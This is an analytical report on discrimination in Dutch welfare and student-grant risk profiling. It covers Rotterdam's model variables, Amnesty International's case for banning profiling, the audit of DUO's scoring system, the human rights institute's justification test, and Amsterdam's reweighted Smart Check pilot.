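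The definition of the target also matters. Weerts points out that some groups may make more mistakes because Dutch is not their first language, so a poor definition of "fraud" can lead to indirect discrimination. Rotterdam's target combined mistakes with deliberate fraud. Low literacy was relevant because a misread form counted as a violation, but it would have had no obvious relevance if the city had been looking only for people who hid income on purpose.

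If the purpose is as broad as "prevent incorrect payments", any variable that predicts incorrect payments is relevant, so testing for relevance adds nothing to the statistics. One solution is for the city to name the particular error it is looking for. If it wants to find unreported housemates, living arrangements are clearly relevant and assertiveness is not. But weighing is still necessary with a narrow purpose, because low literacy would be relevant to finding forms that people had misunderstood.

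### Relevance and prediction

A variable can predict an outcome without being relevant in the committee's sense. Rotterdam's data used a numerical code for each of 265 languages. Many people had the code 0, which the city admitted it did not understand, and Lighthouse Reports found that these people were over-represented in the high-risk group. The code was useful to the model, but no official could have explained to a recipient what it had to do with their benefit.

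Free-text notes had a similar problem. When the city converted them into data, it recorded only whether a note existed, so a caseworker's compliment would have counted the same as a complaint. The committee therefore excluded the notes.

Relevance is harder to judge when an explanation is easy to invent. For example, parents might make more errors because they have more paperwork or because their households change more often. That would make the number of children relevant, although the committee rejected that variable. The committee asked only for a reasonable connection, and explanations like these could meet that standard. A stricter test would require the city to state its explanation in advance and look for evidence of it. If parents make more errors because their households change more often, the errors should mostly concern the household.

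A variable can be a proxy even when there is a good reason to use it. The committee accepted missed appointments as evidence that a person was not cooperating, but someone with low literacy may miss an appointment, or need a reminder to send in documents, because they could not read the letter. These two accepted variables could therefore bring back some of the information that the committee had excluded. People who share a home also scored higher, and sharing may be more common among recent migrants who cannot afford to live alone.

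Judging variables one at a time makes this easy to miss, as the example of the customers called Andrea showed. The committee provided some protection by recommending that experts check the finished profile and that cities use random samples to monitor it for bias. But its advice contains no measurements of how strongly the variables correlate with origin, individually or together. A city that adopted the six accepted variables would still have to test how well they predicted a recipient's origin.

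### Amnesty's case against all profiling

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) rejects the search for acceptable variables altogether. Amnesty, which surveyed 133 academic publications, defines risk profiling as estimating how likely people are to break a rule. The definition covers simple rules written by officials as well as trained models, even if a human makes the final decision.

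Amnesty International starts from the same fact as people who defend judging variables by relevance, which is that almost every useful feature correlates with race. They conclude that correlation cannot be a reason to exclude a variable, while Amnesty concludes that no choice of variables can prevent profiling from treating groups differently. Discrimination affects people's housing, work and health, so information about their group is spread across their whole record. Amnesty mentions living arrangements and missed medical appointments, which are close to two of the variables the committee accepted.

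Different treatment is unlawful only if it lacks an objective justification, and Amnesty International argues that a higher detection rate is not enough to justify profiling. A correlation does not establish that a characteristic causes fraud, and finding more violations does not mean there will be fewer in future. Also, if officials check one group more often because of a profile, they will find more violations in it, which makes the group look riskier the next time the city trains its model.

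An alternative is random selection, which gives everyone the same chance of a check. Amnesty International reports that a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism recommended in May 2026 that random selection replace data-driven profiling. The commission had found little convincing evidence that profiling is more effective.

Amnesty International therefore wants states to prohibit profiling in social security, policing and migration. It would still allow checks based on facts about the individual, such as a difference between a person's declared income and the income their employer reports. Even these checks would need testing in case they fell disproportionately on marginalised groups.

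### The best reply

The first part of this argument is largely right, but it shows only that profiling needs a justification. Whether a particular profile is justified depends on how well it works, what happens to the people selected and what alternatives exist, all of which vary between systems. Amnesty International goes too far when it writes that a simple correlation "says nothing inherently meaningful" about how likely someone is to break a rule. If 20% of one group and 10% of another have errors in their claims, group membership predicts errors, whatever the cause. The better objection is that group membership may not be a fair reason to investigate someone.

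Random selection also burdens both the city and welfare recipients, because it takes more checks to find the same number of errors. If random checks found an error 21% of the time and checks based on a profile did so 31.5% of the time, roughly the improvement Rotterdam reported, the city would have to check 1,000 people at random to find 210 errors, and 790 of them would have correct claims. With the profile, it would check 667 people, of whom 457 would have correct claims.

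Whether a minority benefits from the profile depends on its share of the unnecessary checks. If the minority makes up 40% of the people with correct claims, it would receive 316 of the 790 unnecessary checks under random selection. If it received 70% of the 457 unnecessary checks under the profile, it would have about the same number, 320, while those on everyone else would fall from 474 to 137. The profile would still treat the groups very unequally. If the minority's share were below about 69%, both groups would have fewer unnecessary checks than under random selection.

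Amnesty International would object to the calculation itself, since it holds that people have a right to equal treatment even when this costs the state more. That objection is serious when a profile is used merely to save money, but weaker when random selection would mean several hundred more stressful checks on people who have done nothing wrong.

Dutch institutions have so far preferred setting conditions on risk profiling to banning it. In its *Toetsingskader risicoprofilering* (2025), the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) urges organisations to be extremely reluctant to use risk profiling, and considers it lawful only if they do everything possible to prevent discrimination. Using race itself as a factor is always prohibited. In *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*, members of parliament Six Dijkstra and Kathmann propose a law that would require a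 qualitative and a quantitative test of the government's profiling algorithms. They argue that profiling can make social provision more effective and affordable.

This reply would not have justified Rotterdam's model. The city had little data on young people, even though the model gave them the highest scores. It also could not explain one of its language codes and found no way to rule out bias related to origin. A defender of profiling could point to the Dutch student-grant checks, whose profile found misuse far more often than random selection did, as a sign that a better system might be justified. But the city should have to show this, and Rotterdam did not do so in about five years of using the model and trying to improve it.

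Under random selection, people with low literacy would still have faced a disproportionate share of penalties. In the example of 10,000 recipients, they would make up 20% of those checked but a third of those with an error, and so of those facing a penalty. The two sides agree that the remedy is to help recipients. The committee wanted officials to help people correct their mistakes, and Amnesty International recommends simpler procedures, plain-language guidance and accessible help desks so that people make fewer mistakes.

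## Two Dutch benefit checks that used neutral variables: student grants and Amsterdam welfare

The committee that judged Rotterdam's variables relied on argument rather than measuring how each one affected people of different origins. Researchers and journalists have measured these effects in two other Dutch systems whose variables looked neutral. One was a points system that the student finance agency DUO used for more than a decade. The other was Smart Check, Amsterdam's model for screening welfare applications. The city tried to make the model fair to migrants and shelved it after a three-month pilot.

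### How DUO scored students

Dutch students can receive a grant for living away from their parents, but some claimed it while registered at an address where they did not live. To find them, DUO scored more than 350,000 students from 2012 to 2023, using a system that Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues describe in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*.

Each student received between 0 and 180 points, based on their type of education, their age and the distance between their registered address and their parents' home. Vocational students, younger students and students living near their parents scored higher. The system used fixed rules and no machine learning.

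A score of 60 to 79 meant high risk, and 80 or more meant very high risk. A score of 0 meant the risk was unknown, for instance because DUO did not know the distance. DUO's analysts then followed operational instructions to decide whom to investigate, and chose mostly from the higher categories.

Holstege and colleagues say that the algorithm lacked justification. Distance might matter because a student whose course is 150 kilometres away needs a room there, while a student registered a few streets from home could still be living at home, perhaps using the address of a relative nearby. But this explanation is speculation about students' behaviour rather than evidence of it.

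### Why the score differed by origin

DUO had no data on students' origins. After people raised concerns about bias, it asked Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, to count grant recipients by country of birth and origin for five years between 2014 and 2022. The office supplied only group totals, rounded to the nearest ten. Holstege and colleagues classed students as having a non-European migration background if they or at least one parent was born outside Europe.

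The main analysis used the figures for 2014, the last year in which all types of students could receive the grant. Of the 248,649 recipients that year, 214,599 had a known risk score. DUO gave extra points to students in vocational education and to those living within 10 kilometres of their parents, and students with a non-European background were more common in both groups.

DUO treated younger students as riskier, but students over 22 were more likely to have a non-European background. An auditor who looked only at age might therefore have concluded that the score favoured students with a non-European background. Combining age with distance changed the pattern, because these students were strongly over-represented among 15- to 18-year-olds living within a kilometre of their parents.

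The link with distance probably exists partly because many migrant families live in large cities, where a student can move out and still study nearby. A short distance would then reflect where the family lives as much as whether the student has really left home.

### Searching for groups without data on origin

Most organisations cannot make this comparison, because European privacy law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity. Holstege and colleagues therefore tested whether a clustering program could have revealed the problem without such data. They gave it the three characteristics and whether DUO had labelled each student high-risk, which here includes the very high category. The program worked as follows:

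1. It started with all the students in one cluster.
2. It looked for the cluster in which the high-risk label varied most. If a share *p* of a cluster has the label, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). This is 0.5 when half the students are high-risk and only 0.17 when 3% are.
3. It split that cluster in two. To do this, it set up two typical profiles, such as a vocational student aged 19 or 20 living 2 to 5 kilometres away, and assigned each student to the profile that matched more of their characteristics. It then changed each profile to the most common values among its students and assigned everyone again.
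4. It repeated the second and third steps until another split would have made a cluster too small. The researchers tried minimum sizes from 5,000 to 30,000 and kept the one that separated the clusters best.

The researchers used 80% of the students to form the clusters and the other 20% to test whether the differences between clusters could be due to chance. They also made the test stricter to account for the number of comparisons. The program found three clusters, and the differences between them were highly statistically significant.

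| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 56,354 | 123,203 | 35,042 |
| Typical members | University students, often aged 19 or 20, living far from their parents | Students in higher professional education | Vocational students living near their parents, more often aged 15–18 or 25–50 |
| Labelled high-risk | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Estimated share with a non-European background | 10% | 17% | 41% |

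The researchers added the last row afterwards. Each of the 160 possible combinations of education, age and distance falls into a single cluster, so the researchers could estimate the share in a cluster by averaging the official figures for its combinations.

The table roughly shows the effect of the score alone. If origin made no further difference within each cluster, DUO would have labelled about 28% of students with a non-European background high-risk, compared with 18% of other students.

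Students with a non-European background were only about three times as likely as others to fall into cluster 3, so Sharma's test would not have flagged the cluster as a proxy, just as it would not have flagged low literacy in the Rotterdam example. Some of the 160 combinations may have come closer to being flagged.

### What the clusters could not show

The significance test adds less than it seems to, because DUO's score depended entirely on the three characteristics used to form the clusters, so clusters with different characteristics were almost bound to have different scores. The useful result is the description of cluster 3, but someone still has to recognise that vocational students who live near their parents are relatively likely to have a migration background. Holstege and colleagues present the method as a starting point for discussion and say that it cannot establish unlawful discrimination.

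The program also treated distance ranges as unordered labels, so 1 to 2 kilometres counted as no closer to 2 to 5 kilometres than to 50 to 500.

The audit also did not show whether the high scores were justified. DUO had manually reviewed only 3,179 students, so the researchers compared how often it labelled each group high-risk rather than how often the label was wrong. Statistics Netherlands did not supply data on individual students' origins, so the percentages in the last row are estimates.

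### Manual selection, and the apology

After the scoring, according to Weerts, analysts manually selected students with a non-European background for home visits six times as often as students of Dutch or European origin. This gap is much larger than the one the scores seem to have produced, which suggests that the analysts' choices added to it. But the analysts drew mainly from the higher categories, where the difference in scores may have been wider than average, so the two effects are hard to separate completely.

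In 2024, the education minister apologised on behalf of the government for the indirect discrimination and announced a €61 million compensation plan. Holstege and colleagues write that the unequal treatment went unnoticed for over ten years, but the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) says that people inside the agency pointed to possible discriminatory effects early on and that nobody followed this up.

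### What an objective justification requires

DUO did not use origin as a criterion, so its profile was a case of indirect discrimination, which an organisation can defend with an objective justification. The 2025 framework from the College voor de Rechten van de Mens sets out what this defence requires when an authority uses risk profiles. It covers only nationality and race, which in Dutch law includes ethnic origin. The framework rules out the defence if a profile uses race directly or if the profiling is fully automated.

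The authority must first find out whether its profile affects groups unequally. The framework treats selection as a disadvantage even if the person never notices the check, because it raises their chance of a penalty. The framework also lists criteria known to correlate with origin, including language, postcode, income, family composition and a recently issued citizen service number. The list includes vocational education but not distance from parents, although the Institute stresses that the list is incomplete and expects authorities to look for other proxies themselves.

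If the effects are unequal, the authority has to answer four questions. Some lawyers treat the last two as a single test of necessity.

| Question | Evidence required |
| --- | --- |
| Is the aim legitimate? | A legal power to enforce the rule, a real need to do so, and a written record of the purpose |
| Is the profile suitable? | More violations found than by random checks, first in a trial without penalties and then through regular monitoring, with each factor measured separately |
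| Is it necessary? | No reasonable alternative that treats groups less unequally, even if the alternative costs slightly more or works slightly less well |
| Is it proportionate? | A gain that outweighs the harm, considering the size of both, how intrusive the check is, the risk of stigma and the importance of the rule |

A person who complains of discrimination only has to make it plausible that the profile treated groups unequally. The authority then has to disprove the unequal treatment or justify it. The Institute explains that individuals usually see only their own case, while the authority holds the information that would reveal a pattern.

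### Applying the test to distance

Distance from parents would be relevant to DUO's purpose even if every student had the same origin, so it passes the strong version of the relevance argument. The state's legitimate interest in paying the grant only to students who qualify would also easily satisfy the first question, but the other three are harder.

To show that distance is suitable, DUO would need results from random checks. Its ordinary records would not be enough, because it investigated mostly students with high scores and learned little about the rest. Suppose that random checks produced the following rates of wrongly claimed grants:

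| | Vocational students | University students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Living near their parents | 8% | 8% |
| Living further away | 2% | 2% |
| Share who live near their parents | 50% | 10% |
| All students of this type | 5% | 2.6% |

Among students who live equally close to their parents, education makes no difference to how often they break the rule. Vocational students break it almost twice as often overall, as the bottom row shows, but only because more of them live near their parents. Distance would therefore pass the suitability test and education would fail it, although an official could easily have thought of a reason why education was relevant.

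This matters for DUO because its profile as a whole found misuse far more often than random selection did, but research cited by the College voor de Rechten van de Mens found that several of the individual factors were not effective. Both findings can be true, because one strong factor can make a profile successful while the others contribute only to the unequal treatment.

A few hundred checks of each group would be enough to show the difference between 8% and 2% clearly. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 4% and 3% at the conventional 5% significance level, DUO would have to check about 5,300 students in each group. If each check is a home visit, an agency would have to disturb more than 10,000 people, nearly all of them innocent, to find out whether a weak factor works.

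The next question is whether DUO could achieve its aim in a way that treats groups less unequally. If the two types of student in the example are equally numerous, random checks would find misuse in 3.8% of cases, compared with 8% among students living near their parents. Random selection would be much less effective, so it might not count as a reasonable alternative. Asking students for a tenancy agreement or proof of rent before anyone visits them would be a better candidate. If this caught nearly as many false claims, DUO could not justify using distance to select students for home visits just because visits caught slightly more.

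Finally, DUO would have to weigh the gain against the harm. In the example, 92 of every 100 students selected by distance live where they say they do. The framework counts home visits, body searches and public arrests as very burdensome, while a check of the population register that the person never notices may weigh less. It also says substantial unequal effects on ethnic groups will be very hard to justify. Distance might therefore justify a request for documents but not a home visit, even though its relevance and correlation with origin are the same in both cases.

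The framework has no numerical thresholds, including for how much less effective an alternative may be, so two conscientious authorities could reach different conclusions from the same results. Both would still need those results, and DUO used its score for years without them.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to collect much of this evidence before relying on its model. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and reject a larger share of those it investigated. It also wanted the model to outperform its caseworkers and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

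Smart Check used 15 features to predict whether an application deserved investigation. None referred explicitly to sex, racial background or another protected attribute, but the designers knew that some might be proxies. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that calculates each feature's contribution separately, so that an official can see what raised a score. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home.

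The city trained the model on its own past investigations and admitted that the labels depended partly on subjective judgement. Staff had considered the application worth investigating in more than half of the training cases, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The model therefore learned from a population very different from the one it would later score.

### Testing for bias

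The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Human experts checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Overall, it was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. The caseworkers' errors affected women more than men, and Dutch applicants more than non-Dutch ones.

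Whether the model looked unfair, and to whom, depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports obtained these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
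| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but it disadvantaged Dutch applicants by the last one, because flags on them were more likely to be mistaken. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly.

Lighthouse Reports describes the trade-off between such measures as mathematically guaranteed whenever the groups differ in how often they need investigation. This is partly right. Let *p* be the share of a group that needs investigation, *t* the share of those cases that the model finds, and *d* the share of its flags that are wrong. Then the share of people wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation is:

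*p* / (1 − *p*) × *d* / (1 − *d*) × *t*

The figures in the table imply that *p* was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. If the model had found cases equally well in both groups (the same *t*) and its flags had been equally reliable (the same *d*), innocent non-Dutch applicants would still have been about 1.7 times as likely to face an investigation. No model could have closed every gap at once, but a more accurate one can reduce several together.

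The difference in *p* also came from human decisions about who deserved investigation. If staff judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, part of the difference was due to errors in the labels.

### Reweighting the training data

Amsterdam kept its remaining features and changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave cases that deserved investigation more weight if the applicant had a Western nationality and less if the applicant did not. It did the reverse for cases that did not deserve investigation.

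For example, suppose the training data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom deserved investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. The city could weight each of the 40 Western applicants at 1.25 and each of the 60 non-Western applicants at 0.83, so that both groups count as 50. It would weight the remaining 60 Western applicants at 0.83 and the remaining 40 non-Western applicants at 1.25. In the weighted data, half of each group deserves investigation, so nationality no longer predicts the outcome, and a model gains little from using other features to infer nationality. The city needs to know people's nationality when it trains the model but not when it scores a new applicant.

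On the earlier applications, this worked as intended, and Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags. But it also substantially widened the gap in how reliable a flag was for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The original model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap grew too. The city had tried to correct only differences related to nationality.

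### The pilot

From June to August 2023, Amsterdam used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The bias returned in a different form, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

It also failed on its other aims. The number of investigations rose, and the chance that one would find a problem hardly changed. In late November 2023, the city announced that it would shelve the project.

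Lighthouse Reports could explain only part of this. The cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low for a population in which far fewer people needed investigation than in the training data, and the city could have raised it. The reversal between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants is harder to explain. The weights may have overcorrected when the model was used on a different mix of applicants, but nobody has shown this. The city also could not compare the model's results with those of its caseworkers during the pilot, because the model had replaced them for those three months.

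The evidence has some weaknesses. For privacy reasons, the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them only totals, and it could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. But its internal reports broadly agree with the findings, and it had little reason to invent figures that made its project look bad.

Lighthouse Reports describes no change to the 15 features between the first test and the pilot, yet the group wrongly flagged more often changed from non-Dutch to Dutch applicants. An expert who judged each feature in advance could not have predicted both results, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to rule out bias by approving a list of features.

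### Weerts on the limits of quantitative methods

In her January 2026 report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts argues against treating fairness as a target for a program to optimise. She reviewed the technical literature and interviewed 14 data professionals who work in or near the Dutch public sector. None used the standard "debiasing" methods, and several were reluctant to use them.

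She mainly objects that these methods ignore why groups differ. A model may make more mistakes about one group because it has too little data on them, because the labels are wrong, or because inequality in society has made the groups really differ. A program that equalises error rates treats all three cases alike, and it can reach its target by making more mistakes about the group that had fewer. If past investigators judged some applicants too harshly, reweighting can balance the totals, but it does not reveal which labels were wrong.

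Weerts also doubts that removing the obvious proxies will help much, because an accurate machine-learning model can recover the same information from other features. An agency using a points system like DUO's can drop the criterion responsible, but one using a complex model may have to change what the model predicts, as when a hospital predicts a direct measure of illness instead of healthcare costs.

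She thinks relevance matters both for a feature itself and for how a model uses it. Work experience is relevant to hiring, for example, but a model trained on past decisions that discriminated by age might learn to mark applicants down for having more of it. An expert who approved "years of experience" from a list of inputs would not notice this. An employer who cannot explain what the model does with a feature will struggle to justify any unequal effect.

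Statistics can support a legal defence but cannot replace it. An analyst has to decide which outcome counts as a disadvantage, which groups to compare, who belongs in the comparison and how large a difference is acceptable. Weerts describes all of these choices as partly normative. The American four-fifths rule, which California uses in employment cases, has no legal force in the Netherlands. Error rates are also hard to measure, because agencies usually know the true outcome only for people they have already investigated.

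Her interviewees found weighing benefits against harms one of the hardest parts of the work, and several felt that their organisations left too much of this weighing to developers. The interviewees also often lacked data on origin, although Statistics Netherlands can sometimes help, as it did with DUO.

Amsterdam's experience fits Weerts's criticism well. The city corrected a difference without establishing whether it came from biased labels or from real differences between applicants, and the correction did not last. But a single three-month pilot with a badly chosen cut-off is weak evidence that reweighting never works. The DUO case shows the value of measurement. DUO held no data on students' origin, and official statistics confirmed that its checks had treated students unequally.

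### The government's response

In a letter to parliament on 19 June 2025, the interior minister, Uitermark, welcomed the Institute's framework and promised to promote it among municipalities and other public bodies (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). She did not accept that the risks were a reason to stop profiling. In her view, profiles are sometimes useful and effective, can spare people unnecessary checks, and can help officials offer support or correct mistakes. She wrote that agencies should use them only with the greatest possible care, transparency and monitoring.

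The letter contained few new obligations. The minister saw no added value in further training courses for municipalities and preferred to publicise the framework through existing channels. She also pointed to tools her ministry had already developed, including a protocol for officials who suspect that an algorithm discriminates.

On 27 March 2026, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2026) announced a plan to extend the General Equal Treatment Act to all government action, on every ground the Act protects. The Act now applies mainly to employers, businesses and public bodies acting in similar roles. The change would let people take many more complaints about the government to the Institute, which is free to use and issues authoritative but non-binding opinions. The Institute can also examine how a decision was made, whereas an administrative court looks mainly at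 the decision itself.

The ministry acknowledges that the extension would not change what the government may do, because the constitution already forbids it to discriminate. The extension would also make little difference to complaints like those about DUO, because the Act already covers racial discrimination in social benefits, including student finance. Students could have asked the Institute for an opinion while DUO was still using the score, but they would have needed some reason to suspect that their home visit was part of a pattern.
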